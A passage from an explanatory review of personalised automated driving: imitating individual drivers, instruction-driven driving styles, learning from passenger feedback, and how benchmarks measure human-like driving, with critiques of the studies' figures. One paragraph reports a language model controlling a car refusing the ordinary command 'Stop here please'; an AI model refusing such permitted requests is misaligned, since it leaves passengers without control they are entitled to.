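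It is less certain that the rest of a person's style stays the same when the aggression changes. Two habits, the smallest gap a driver leaves and the time spent in the left lane, did not correlate significantly with the direction of aggression. But with so few drivers, a correlation has to exceed about .42 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Schrum and colleagues suggest that the smallest gap played little part because impatient drivers could overtake instead of tailgating. The gap would probably matter more in heavy traffic.

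More than a quarter of the passengers preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Nine of the 24 found the aggressive version more comfortable than the copy. Conscientious people tended to favour caution, while people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version above the copy. This last result conflicts with most research on passengers, in which even aggressive drivers chose a gentle car.

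Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they compared many traits with many ratings, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. They also report a correlation of .16 between trust and perceived similarity, with a p-value of .001, but with 96 ratings a correlation that small has a p-value of about .12, so at least one figure is wrong.

### From a driver's profile to a driving style

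*Drive My Way* applies embeddings to a network that drives from camera images. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive 20 scenarios in CARLA, including overtaking, merging, turning across traffic and braking for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. Everyone faced the same scenarios, unlike the drivers in NGSIM.

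The first stage of training links each profile to the way that person drives. One encoder turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a short stretch of driving, using the images, the car's motion and the driver's actions. A contrastive loss then pulls the two lists together if they belong to the same driver and pushes them apart if they don't. For a given stretch of driving, it works with the probability that driver j was at the wheel:

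probability of driver j = e^(simⱼ/τ) / (sum of e^(sim/τ) over all drivers)

Here simⱼ is the similarity between the driving and driver j's profile, which is 1 when the two lists point the same way, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose there are only three drivers and the temperature is 0.1. If a stretch of Anna's driving has a similarity of 0.8 to her own profile and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others, the three exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, so Anna's probability is 0.997. The loss is the negative logarithm of this, about 0.003, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the similarities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, her probability would be 0.72 and the loss 0.33, and training would mainly separate her from the driver at 0.4. The low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. At a temperature of 1, even the first set of similarities would give her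 a probability of only 0.49.

After this stage, the car gets the embedding from the profile alone, so a new owner would only have to fill in a form. Relying on the profile is surprising, because the questionnaire answers of the 62 drivers near Kempten had little to do with how they took curves. The researchers aligned the driving model with only 25 of their drivers and kept five for testing, so it had few examples from which to learn how a new driver's profile relates to their driving.

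The second stage trains the network to use the embedding when driving. An existing driving model, SimLingo, supplies a base plan for speed and steering, and a new part of the network adds a small correction to each. If the base plan is to pass a junction at 8 metres per second and Anna would usually take it at 9, the right correction is +1 metre per second. The base plan keeps the car on its route, so the new part only has to learn how Anna's driving differs from that plan.

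The network learns the corrections by reinforcement learning. In each situation it tries four of them, and each receives a reward based on how closely the resulting action matches the driver's. Corrections with above-average rewards become more likely. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the network will choose the first two more often and the others less.

To make the network respond when the profile changes, the researchers also replay Anna's drive with the profile of the driver least like her, and rescale her actions by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. The formula in the paper inverts this ratio. If Anna accelerates twice as hard as Ben on average, the target with Ben's profile should be half her acceleration, but the formula doubles it. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the finished model drives gently for the cautious drivers and briskly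 for the others.

### How an instruction changes the driving

Anna may also want something different today, and say "I'm late for work". To make the car respond, *Drive My Way* changes the weights in its reward:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is 1 at a preferred speed and falls as the car's speed moves away from it. A language model proposes the weights, the limits and the preferred speed for each instruction and situation.

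Suppose the car can drive at 10 metres per second with a time to collision of 3 seconds, or at 7 metres per second with a time to collision of 5 seconds. Both options are comfortable, and efficiency drops to 0.5 when the speed differs from the preferred speed by 3 metres per second.

| Instruction | Weights (safety, efficiency, comfort) | Safety threshold | Preferred speed | Reward at 10 m/s | Reward at 7 m/s |
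|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 s | 7 m/s | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Aggressive | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 s | 10 m/s | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The instruction therefore changes what counts as safe as well as how much safety matters. A time to collision of 3 seconds gets a safety score of zero in the conservative setting and the maximum score in the aggressive one.

### Style at the cost of safety

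The researchers tested the car in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of routes in CARLA, and ended a route as soon as the car hit anything. They compared it with SimLingo and with a version of their own model whose weights stayed the same for every instruction.

| Model | Instruction | Success rate | Driving score | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Conservative | 65.6% | 78.2 | 7.21 m/s |
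| SimLingo | Aggressive | 65.8% | 78.6 | 7.66 m/s |
| Fixed weights | Conservative | 71.1% | 81.5 | 7.75 m/s |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 71.0% | 82.2 | 7.86 m/s |
| *Drive My Way* | Conservative | 71.6% | 82.7 | 6.18 m/s |
| *Drive My Way* | Neutral | 71.0% | 82.0 | 6.34 m/s |
| *Drive My Way* | Aggressive | 67.4% | 79.5 | 7.72 m/s |

The car drove 25% faster when given an aggressive instruction than when given a conservative one, but it also failed on 32.6% of routes instead of 28.4%. With fixed weights, the instruction had little effect on speed or success rate, so the changing weights seem to cause both the distinct styles and the extra failures. Even in aggressive mode, the car succeeded slightly more often than SimLingo, but it failed on more than a quarter of the routes in every mode, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

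The time savings may also be exaggerated. Average travel time fell 43%, from 47.4 to 26.9 seconds, but a car that drives 25% faster over the same distance saves only 20%. Routes that ended early in a crash may account for some of the difference.

Two small user studies tested whether people noticed the styles. In the first, ten evaluators compared a driver's recorded drives with the model's imitation and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. The researchers also grouped all the drivers by style and checked how often a classifier put the imitation in the right group. For comparison, they used an older method that gives the network each driver's preferences for speed and comfort.

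| Driver | In training? | Right group, *Drive My Way* | Right group, older method | Similarity, *Drive My Way* | Similarity, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 92% | 42% | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 92% | 58% | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 | No | 83% | 25% | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | No | 83% | 33% | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The results for drivers 3 and 4 are encouraging, because the model's only information about them was their profiles. But there were only three test routes for each of four types of scenario, so 92% probably means 11 routes out of 12. Matching a driver's group is also much easier than matching the driver's own style. If Anna and driver 1 were in the same group, a car that drove like driver 1 would get a perfect score for imitating Anna.

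In the second study, which tested the instructions, five evaluators scored short clips from 0 to 10. *Drive My Way* averaged 8.4, the label-based model 7.7 and SimLingo 6.9. The evaluators seem to have judged partly by their own taste. One gave the conservative clips of *Drive My Way* an average of 9.0 and the aggressive ones 7.7, while another gave the conservative clips 8.0 and the aggressive ones 9.2, and each kept the same preference in all four types of scenario. They would have had little reason to differ so consistently if they had judged only whether the car followed the instruction.

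### Talking to a real car

*Drive My Way* has run only in a simulator, but researchers at Purdue University have built a system that takes spoken instructions in a real car, a modified Lexus. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, called Talk2Drive. Speech recognition turns the passenger's words into text, which goes to GPT-4 over the internet along with the speed limit, the weather and the traffic ahead. GPT-4 returns a short program that sets the target speed and how far ahead the steering controller aims. The car rejects the program if its format is wrong or the target speed is above the limit.

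The tests took place on a proving ground and in a car park, with a person ready to take over. When drivers gave direct commands on the highway section, such as "Drive as fast as you can", they took over in 33% of trips with the comparison system and 7% with Talk2Drive. With vague hints, such as "I feel a bit motion-sick right now", the rates were 77% and 31%. But the comparison system reacted only to keywords such as "accelerate", so it could not have responded to a hint. The result shows GPT-4 can interpret what passengers mean, which is different from identifying their driving style.

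Talk2Drive also stores each person's commands and later comments, such as "a little bit too fast", and includes them in the next request to GPT-4. In a test with three drivers, this memory reduced takeover rates from 14% to 7%, from 23% to 8% and from 29% to 18%.

The safety results are worse than the paper suggests. When the car did not yield at a junction, its time to collision was 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.14 for human drivers. The car's time is below the safety threshold of 1.5 seconds, but the paper describes it as above.

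In a second experiment, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 with a smaller model that runs inside the car and also receives camera images (*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*). The model adjusts how firmly the car accelerates and steers along a planned path. Seven people gave instructions on a test track and rode with both this system and a standard controller, without knowing which was which. Takeovers fell by 71% for direct commands, 50% for less direct ones and 77% for hints.

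These percentages come from few takeovers. The reported rates are consistent with 105 pairs of trips, with seven takeovers in the new system and 24 in the standard one. The 50% reduction would be a drop from four takeovers to two. The overall difference is still large. In a smaller test, three people took over in 7% of trips when the system had a memory of earlier feedback and 24% when it did not. This is better evidence of personalisation than a comparison with a standard controller, because only the memory changed.

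Both systems took about 1.6 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. That is quick enough for "drive more gently from now on" but not for "brake!". In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues ran Talk2Drive's software with four language models and 30 spoken commands. Three of the models had average total delays between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds. The fourth, which reasons at length before answering, once took 105 seconds.

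Some of the answers were dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the models, refused the command "Stop here please". In another run, a driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech recognition returned no text, but the system still ordered a lane change to the left. Newer models may be faster and refuse fewer requests, but even a better model could not recover the missing command and would have to prompt the driver to repeat it or do nothing.

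In *PADriver* (Kou, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses each manoeuvre itself. The model receives a picture of the road from above and a text prompt for slow, normal or fast driving. It estimates the danger of each possible action on a scale from 0 to 9, or rules the action out, and the prompt affects how dangerous an action it will choose. The researchers tested each mode in 30 runs of 30 seconds on a simulated motorway.

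| Mode | Average speed | Runs completed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66 km/h | 29 |
| Normal | 72 km/h | 25 |
| Fast | 87 km/h | 17 |

PADriver's fast mode failed 13 times in at most 15 minutes of driving, although Kou and colleagues designed it to put speed first "while ensuring safety". The loss of safety is much larger than in *Drive My Way*, perhaps because PADriver has no separate base plan to limit what the style can change. PADriver also takes 1.4 seconds to make each decision. The simulator can pause for that time, but on a real road a car at 87 km/h would travel 34 metres.

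A car that drives from memory can also be very sensitive to which experiences it has stored. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents* (2026) tested language models that drive using stored experiences. Swapping one set of eight experiences for another turned a driver that crashed in every hazardous episode into one so timid that it ran out of time in all of them. A passenger's first few trips could have a similarly large effect on a car that learns this way.

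### How people drive and how they want to be driven

The main objection to copying a driver, raised by Basu and colleagues, is that Anna's recordings may not show how she wants to be driven. *Drive My Way* rewards the car for matching recorded actions, so if Anna tailgates, a perfectly trained car will tailgate too. High similarity ratings don't answer this objection, because they show only that the car drives like her.

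MAVERIC starts with a copy of the person's driving style and makes it more cautious or more aggressive. This is a partial answer, because someone still has to decide how much to change the style, which Schrum and colleagues leave to future research.

The car can learn more directly from Anna's reactions while it is driving. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did this for a system that controls only speed while the driver supervises. Earlier research on the same system found that people often press a pedal because they dislike the car's speed, not because they have to, and that they do so consistently in particular places. Someone may correct the car in two bends on the way to work but not in the others. Schwager and colleagues therefore adjust the speed separately for each place.

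People tend to react late and too strongly, so the software adjusts a driver's correction instead of simply replaying it. It first extends the correction backwards by half its length, up to 3 seconds, to cover the moments that made the driver intervene. It then averages the car's planned speed and the driver's, and smooths the result. If the car planned 80 km/h and the driver sped up to 90, it will plan about 85 next time. If the driver is happy with 85, the adjustment stops there. If they speed up to 90 again, the next plan is 87.5.

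In a simulator study with 43 people, this system significantly increased satisfaction and reduced the number of interventions. This is better evidence than a similarity score because people judged the car while it was driving them. But all the participants already used driver assistance regularly, and the study compared the system only with one that never adapted. To show that learning from corrections works better than copying, the study would also have needed a car trained on each person's own driving.

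Software can also learn a passenger's preferences from comparisons between rides. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that infers how much a passenger cares about speed, smoothness and motion sickness from which of two rides they liked better. Suppose ride A has a penalty of 6 for lost speed and 2 for harshness, and ride B has 2 and 5. With equal weights of 0.5, the total penalties are 4 and 3.5, and the model predicts a 38% chance that the passenger prefers A. With weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on smoothness, the totals are 3 and 4.25, and the chance is 78%. If the passenger does prefer A, the second pair of weights becomes about twice as plausible relative to the first. After many comparisons, the software can narrow down the weights without any recording of how the passenger drives.

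Unlike *Drive My Way*, this method keeps the weight on collision risk fixed at half of the total. A separate program also checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan and overrides the plan if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. The full method had no collisions in tests, and the program overrode the plan in 1.6% of time steps during training. A fixed weight on collision risk is the better design, because a passenger in a hurry has no reason to want a higher chance of a crash.

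However, the passengers in these tests were formulas. One calculated mood from speed alone, another weighed speed against comfort, and a third gave a good mood until motion sickness crossed a threshold, then a very bad one. The learned weights improved the average mood in seven of nine cases, but the method handles thresholds poorly because a smooth weighted sum can't represent them. With real people, the car would also have to measure mood during the ride, and the title *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* suggests that it shouldn't rely on faces for that. Asking passengers which ride they preferred would be slower but more trustworthy.

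*RESPOND* (2025) gets preferences directly from the user, without using pedals or mood sensors. The system shows its planned action, the user names the action they prefer, and the system stores the answer as a rule, such as accelerating whenever the risk ahead is below 0.6. It applies these rules only when the risk is low. An engineer can read and delete such a rule, which is impossible with a preference spread across a network's parameters.

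Learning from feedback answers the main objection in principle, because it measures how people react to being driven, but the feedback is sparse and ambiguous. A driver who presses the brake might dislike the speed, the gap or the lorry in the next lane, and a driver who does nothing might be content or might not be paying attention. If the car treats inaction as approval, it could gradually settle into a style that nobody has checked. Passengers in a driverless taxi have no pedals, so the company would have to rely on ratings after the ride. A recording of Anna's driving could still give the car a first guess about which situations matter to her, as long as her corrections as a passenger can override it.

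## How can a test show that a car drives like people, or like one person?

Suppose a company has trained its software on Anna's driving and wants to show that the car drives like her. It could film the car on one trip and check whether a person might have driven that way. It could collect a thousand trips and check whether speeds and gaps vary as much as they do among real drivers. Or it could compare the car's trips with Anna's.

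A car can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If every car in a fleet drove exactly like Ben, each trip would look human, but the fleet would lack the variety of real traffic, and Anna's car would not drive like Anna. The right test depends on the purpose. Other road users need each drive to be plausible, a simulator must reproduce the range of driving styles in the population, and a passenger who wants a familiar style needs a car that matches one person's driving.

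### Guessing who is driving

The most direct way to test whether a drive looks human is to have people guess. This is a version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) describes such a test on real roads. After each stage of a ride, passengers said whether they thought the driver was a human or an AI, or that they were not sure. The software, from the Chinese company WeRide, passed for a human in some trials but not most.

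*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) made another driver the judge, which is closer to the situation of people who meet an automated car on the road. A person in one of two linked driving simulators drove straight ahead, either aggressively or conservatively, while another person or the driving model turned left in the other. The first driver then guessed whether a person or the model had made the turn and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that the model came close to real drivers.

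How often passengers call the software human means little unless we also know how often they call human drivers human. If they call the software human in 60% of trials and human drivers human in 90%, they can tell the difference, even though 60% seems good on its own.

Small tests also make it easier for the car to pass as human. Suppose judges can correctly identify the driver 65% of the time. In a test with 20 guesses, at least 15 must be right to make chance an unlikely explanation, and these judges would reach 15 in only about one test in four. In the rest, the researchers would find no significant evidence that anyone could tell the car from a person.

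Judges may also rely on the wrong clues. Someone who expects a machine to drive smoothly might mistake a jerky ride for human driving, so a company could improve its result by making the car drive worse. A car also passes if it drives like any person, including a tired or reckless one.

People are even less reliable judges of whether a car drives like them. About half of the American students who rode with a disguised version of their own driving did not recognise it. Outside evaluators can compare two recordings side by side, as they did for *Drive My Way*, but a similarity score of 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning.

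### Comparing a drive with a recording

Researchers can avoid human judges by comparing the car with a recording of a human driver. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded situation and plans what to do next, and the researchers measure how far its plan is from what the driver did. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

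Small errors matter much more in closed loop. A model that steers slightly too far to the right looks good in open loop, because each new test puts it back where the human driver was, but in closed loop it ends up on the verge. When Kujanpää and colleagues let their XGBoost model drive in simulated NGSIM traffic, its errors accumulated until its speeds were unrealistic.

Scoring a car by its distance from a recording can also penalise good driving. Suppose the recorded driver waits two seconds for a cyclist and then pulls away to 10 metres per second. A car that waits three seconds and then drives identically ends up 10 metres behind, though many people would have waited that long. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) add that once a simulated car has left the recorded path in a dangerous situation, returning to it abruptly may be the least realistic response.

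*Apollo World* (2026), which describes a system for generating simulated driving scenes, shows that simulated road users can become safer yet score worse on distance from recorded paths. Fine-tuning them with reinforcement learning cut their collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, but their average distance from the recorded paths over four seconds rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres.

### Scoring simulated traffic

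The best-known benchmark for simulated traffic compares patterns of behaviour instead of exact paths. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a simulator receives one second of real traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian. Each scene has only one real continuation, so the benchmark measures how likely that continuation would be if the simulator were right, as Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains.

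It does this for ten features. Four describe motion, such as speed and acceleration. Three describe interactions, such as collisions and time to collision, and three describe how road users keep to the road and obey traffic lights. For each feature, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and looks up what share of them falls into the same bin as the recorded value at each moment. Ahmadi and colleagues give the formula, which in simplified form is

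realism = sum over features of (weight × geometric mean of those shares)

Suppose a recorded car spent half of the eight seconds at about 5 metres per second and half at about 10. If the simulated speeds are also split evenly between the two, the simulation gives each recorded speed a probability of 0.5, and the score for speed is 0.5. If 90% of the simulated speeds are near 5 and 10% are near 10, the score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Even a perfect match can score well below 1, so a realism score needs reference points for comparison.

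The figures below use the 2025 version of the benchmark and come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) and *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026).

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone continues at a constant velocity | 0.399 |
| The steerable simulator of Lu and colleagues | 0.715 |
| The five best simulators in *AutoWorld*'s comparison | 0.7852 to 0.7865 |
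| The recorded future itself | 0.833 |

The best simulators score about nine tenths of the way from constant velocity to the recording, and the first- and fifth-place scores differ by only 0.0013. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards.

In this benchmark the simulator controls every vehicle, including the one that represents the automated car. A developer would use other software to control that vehicle, and it may behave in ways the simulator never produces. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried this on nuPlan, another dataset, the share of time that simulated vehicles spent off the road rose from 5.9% to about 13%. A simulator can therefore look more realistic in a benchmark than it will be in use.

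### High realism for the wrong reasons

A higher score does not always mean more human driving. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, points out that collisions and departures from the road make up half of the score, and motion only a fifth. The recordings also contain mistakes. In a random sample of 5,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so the collisions are almost certainly vehicle-tracking errors.

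A simulator gains points by reproducing those errors. To show how much this matters, Cornelisse scored an imaginary driver who copies every recorded movement but never collides or leaves the road. That driver's score of 0.72 would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

The score also does not reflect how often a simulated car crashes within one of the 32 versions. In Cornelisse's experiment, adding one brief collision to every version lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single version hardly changed it. The score does not reflect the order of events either, so a car that starts fast and then slows down can score the same as one that starts slowly and then speeds up.

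Cornelisse recommends measuring safety separately from realism. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained cars through self-play, in which a copy of the same learning model drives every car on the road, and added a penalty for straying too far from the habits in 30 minutes of human driving. They compared the result with a model that had learned by imitation from Waymo's whole training set.

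Among replayed human traffic, the imitation model caused a collision in 1.6% of nine-second tests, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% for the self-play cars. Real drivers crash far less often than 1.6% of the time over such short periods, so the imitation model was less like a human driver than the self-play cars in this respect, although it had learned from far more human driving.

The realism score becomes even weaker evidence if developers train on it. Ahmadi and colleagues used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. All 32 versions of a scene share one score, so they recalculated it 32 times, leaving out a different version each time. If these scores average 0.780 but the score without version 7 is 0.776, version 7 raised the score and receives a reward of 0.004. This is an efficient way to raise realism as the benchmark defines it, but someone else then has to check whether the traffic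 also improved in ways the benchmark does not measure. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds one such check by counting collisions, departures from the road and broken traffic rules among all moving road users, whereas the standard protocol scores only selected ones.

### Does simulated traffic have the right mix of drivers?

None of this shows whether a simulator contains the right variety of drivers. Suppose half of real drivers keep a headway of 0.8 seconds and half keep 2.0. One simulator might give each driver one of these headways for the whole run, while another has every driver drift back and forth between the two. The benchmark pools the values from all moments and all 32 versions, so both simulators can produce the same mix of gaps. The acceleration features would reveal sudden switching but might miss a gradual drift. An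 eight-second run is also too short to show a driver's habits.

Other tests compare the traffic as a whole. *REARL* (2026) tracks the speeds, average spacing, time headways and rate of lane changes in a simulation and intervenes when they move away from those in HighD, the recordings from German motorways. So far it has covered only ten vehicles on a four-lane road for 60 time steps.

A simulator could match all four of these statistics and still combine them wrongly. It might have the right number of fast drivers and the right number of tailgaters, but make the slow drivers tailgate. A better test would follow each simulated driver for ten minutes or more. It would check whether the drivers' personal averages vary as much as those of real people, and whether each driver strays as far from their own average as real people do from theirs. This requires long recordings of many people, which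 neither HighD nor Waymo's nine-second clips provide.

### Labelling real drives by style

Another approach is to sort real drives into styles and test whether a model can drive in each. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 scenarios from OpenScene, a dataset of real driving in the United States and Singapore.

The labels come from a set of rules and from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video. Software first uses the map to place each scenario in one of 11 categories, such as a lane change or a crosswalk, and the vision-language model adds details such as whether there is a car ahead. The rules then label the driver's style by comparing speed, acceleration and gaps with what is usual in that situation. The vision-language model separately labels the style from the video and the measurements.

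If either source rates the driving as aggressive, the final label is aggressive. The label is conservative only if both sources rate the driving as conservative, and in all other cases it is normal. People reviewed the borderline cases. Hao and colleagues chose these rules because each source detected aggressive driving that the other missed, while the vision-language model often confused conservative driving with normal driving.

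The arrangement also skews the labels toward aggressive. Suppose each source labels 10% of drives aggressive and 10% conservative, and for each style the two sources agree on half of the drives that each one picks out. Then 15% of drives end up labelled aggressive and 5% conservative. In StyleDrive, 32.4% of lane changes are labelled aggressive and 12.7% conservative. Some of that difference probably comes from how the sources are combined.

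Some of the rules are also crude. At a crosswalk, a general increase in speed is enough for a drive to be labeled aggressive. Taken literally, this rule covers both a driver who speeds up to get through before a pedestrian and one who stops for the pedestrian and then pulls away.

### What a style label adds

To score a model, Hao and colleagues adapted the score used by NAVSIM, a simulator in which other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. They kept the parts for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and changed the three parts that depend on driving style.

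The limits for comfortable acceleration and jerk are 20% tighter for a conservative drive and 20% looser for an aggressive one. If the plan leads towards a collision, the collision must be at least 1.2 seconds away for a conservative drive, 1.0 for a normal one and 0.8 for an aggressive one. Progress depends on how far the car travels in four seconds compared with the recorded driver:

progress = 1 − 1.2 × ((car's distance − driver's distance) / r)², but never below 0

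Here r is a tolerance of 3 to 7 metres, larger for faster drives. If the driver covered 30 metres, r is 6, so a car that covers 27 or 33 metres scores 0.7 and one that covers 36 scores zero.

Hao and colleagues tested four driving models with and without the style label as an extra input.

| Model | Score without label | Score with label |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| TransFuser | 78.1 | 81.1 |
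| WoTE | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 79.3 | 84.1 |

Three of the models improved. AD-MLP got worse, which the researchers attribute to its lack of cameras or other sensors, since a model without data about the scene can't determine how to drive aggressively in it.

They conclude that the label makes the models drive more like people, but another of their tests suggests that most of the gain depends little on choosing the right style. When they gave DiffusionDrive the same label in every scene, it scored 83.0 with "aggressive", 83.5 with "normal" and 83.9 with "conservative". Most scenes are normal, so the conservative label was usually wrong, yet the model kept nearly all of its improvement. The correct labels added only 0.2 points. The rest of the gain may come from training, where labels help the network separate fast drives from slow ones instead of averaging them, or from the extra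 layers that process the label.

A cautious car can also do well on this score whatever style it is supposed to have. A car gentle enough for the conservative limits also passes the aggressive ones. Only the progress part can penalise it for holding back, because the other parts, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, do not penalise driving that is too safe or too smooth.

In open loop, the label reduced DiffusionDrive's average distance from the recorded driver from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the label describes how the driver drove in the same clip and so gives the model some information about the path it has to predict.

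If users can steer a model towards a driving style, a test also needs to check that the cars keep moving. Lu and colleagues built simulated drivers that respond to settings for safety, speed and other preferences. An early version responded about six times as strongly as the final one to a setting that penalises high speed, but it did so by bringing 76% of the steered vehicles almost to a standstill. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Without a count of nearly stationary cars, the early version would have seemed far easier to control.

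### Measuring how far apart two drivers are

StyleDrive labels clips rather than people, so its labels cannot show whether a car drives like Anna. To show that, researchers need to measure how much two people's driving differs. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a driver who always keeps a 1.5-second headway has the same average as one who alternates between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of measurements. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two measurements. In the kernel used here, the similarity is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The definition is

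MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the sets are alike, values from different sets are as similar as values from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. *Driving Like Yourself* converts the MMD into a similarity score, 1 / (1 + MMD), which is 1 for identical sets.

Suppose Anna's headways on two drives are 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, Ben's are 2.0 and 2.2, and the kernel is e^(−d²/2), where d is the difference in seconds. The average similarity is 0.9901 within each set, counting each value's similarity to itself, and 0.6065 between the sets. MMD² is 0.9901 + 0.9901 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.7672, so the MMD is 0.876 and the score is 0.533.

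With this type of kernel, MMD cannot exceed √2, so the lowest possible score is about 0.41 instead of zero. The score also depends on how quickly the kernel falls. If it falls half as fast, so that a difference of two seconds counts as one second did before, the same four headways give a higher score, 0.674, even though Anna's and Ben's driving has not changed. Scores are therefore comparable only if researchers calculated them in the same way.

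*Driving Like Yourself* applied the measure in a benchmark called Person2Drive. Fifty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive four routes of about one kilometre each in the CARLA simulator. Everyone drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 55 hours. These repetitions are the benchmark's main strength, because they make it possible to separate a person's habits from chance variation in a single drive.

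The researchers chose the ten measures of driving that differed most between people from a longer list. They rescaled each measure separately for every route, so that a fast road would not make everyone look aggressive. Drives by the same person then had an average similarity of 0.941, compared with 0.681 for drives by different people.

That wide gap is good evidence that people have recognisable styles when they repeat the same simulated kilometre. It probably overstates how recognisable those styles are elsewhere. The researchers chose the measures because they separated these particular drivers, and repeated drives in a simulator understate how much one person varies.

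### Does a personalised car drive like its owner?

The same researchers then tried to adapt a car to each of the 50 people. They started with DiffusionDrive and trained a small second network to estimate the ten style measures from a path. For each person, they retrained only the last part of the driving network, so that the style of its planned paths moved closer to that of the person's drives.

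| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Drives by the same person | 0.941 |
| Drives by different people | 0.681 |
| Standard model and a person | 0.665 |
| Model retrained on the person's paths alone | 0.676 |
| Model retrained with the style measures | 0.680 |

At face value, the personalised car drives about as much like its owner as a stranger does. Personalisation closed only about 5% of the gap between the standard model's score and the similarity between one person's own drives.

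But the figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two compare people with people and the others compare a model with a person. Software may differ from every human driver in ways unrelated to personal style, such as steadier steering, and this would lower its similarity to everyone. The scores also vary with test conditions. In another comparison in the same paper, the personalised model scores 0.706 instead of 0.680, a difference larger than the gain from personalisation.

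Retraining moved the car in the right direction for most people (84% on one route and 76% on the other), but the change was small compared with the differences between people. Some of this change may be an artifact of the test, because the retraining aimed at the same ten measures that the score uses.

The paper also argues that training on individuals works better than training on the three usual style categories. Models retrained on aggressive, normal or conservative drives had similarities of only 0.61 to 0.62 with the drivers, lower than the 0.665 of the standard model, which had no retraining. Something in the category training apparently made the models worse, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether categories could work.

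In a study with 50 participants, 76% nevertheless preferred the personalised version to the standard model on the first route, and 72% did on the second. Majorities this large would rarely occur by chance, and the paper presents them as a sign that its similarity score agrees with human perception.

The details don't fit that explanation well. The majority was slightly larger on the first route, where similarity had risen by only 0.006, than on the second, where it had risen by 0.024. The personalised cars' driving score, which measures driving ability and not style, also rose from 58.2 to 70.1 on the Person2Drive routes. Participants may have preferred the more competent car, whether or not it drove like a particular person.

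As further evidence of personal style, the researchers compared the personalised models with one another. Their average similarity was 0.638 on the first route and 0.672 on the second, so the models had not all converged on the same way of driving. But this shows only that the models differ, since Anna's and Ben's could be very different from each other without either driving like its owner.

A line-up would test this more directly. Researchers could have the car trained on Anna's driving drive a route that was not in its training data, then compare its drive with those of all 50 people on that route. By chance, Anna's drives would be the closest match one time in 50. If a steering quirk made the software less similar to everyone, it would lower all 50 similarity scores but mostly leave their order unchanged. The car could still match Anna by copying one conspicuous habit, such as her very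 short headway, so the researchers would have to repeat the line-up without the measure of that habit. If the closest match was usually one of the smoothest drivers in the group, the retraining would have produced a better driver but not a copy of Anna.

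## Which human driving habits should an automated car be allowed to copy?

A car that won the line-up every time would copy all of Anna's driving habits, including those that could get her fined. If she drives past a school at 44 km/h where the limit is 30, the car would too. Somebody has to decide which of her habits the car should not copy. So far carmakers have mostly decided this, and regulators have reacted afterwards.

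### Tesla's speed profiles

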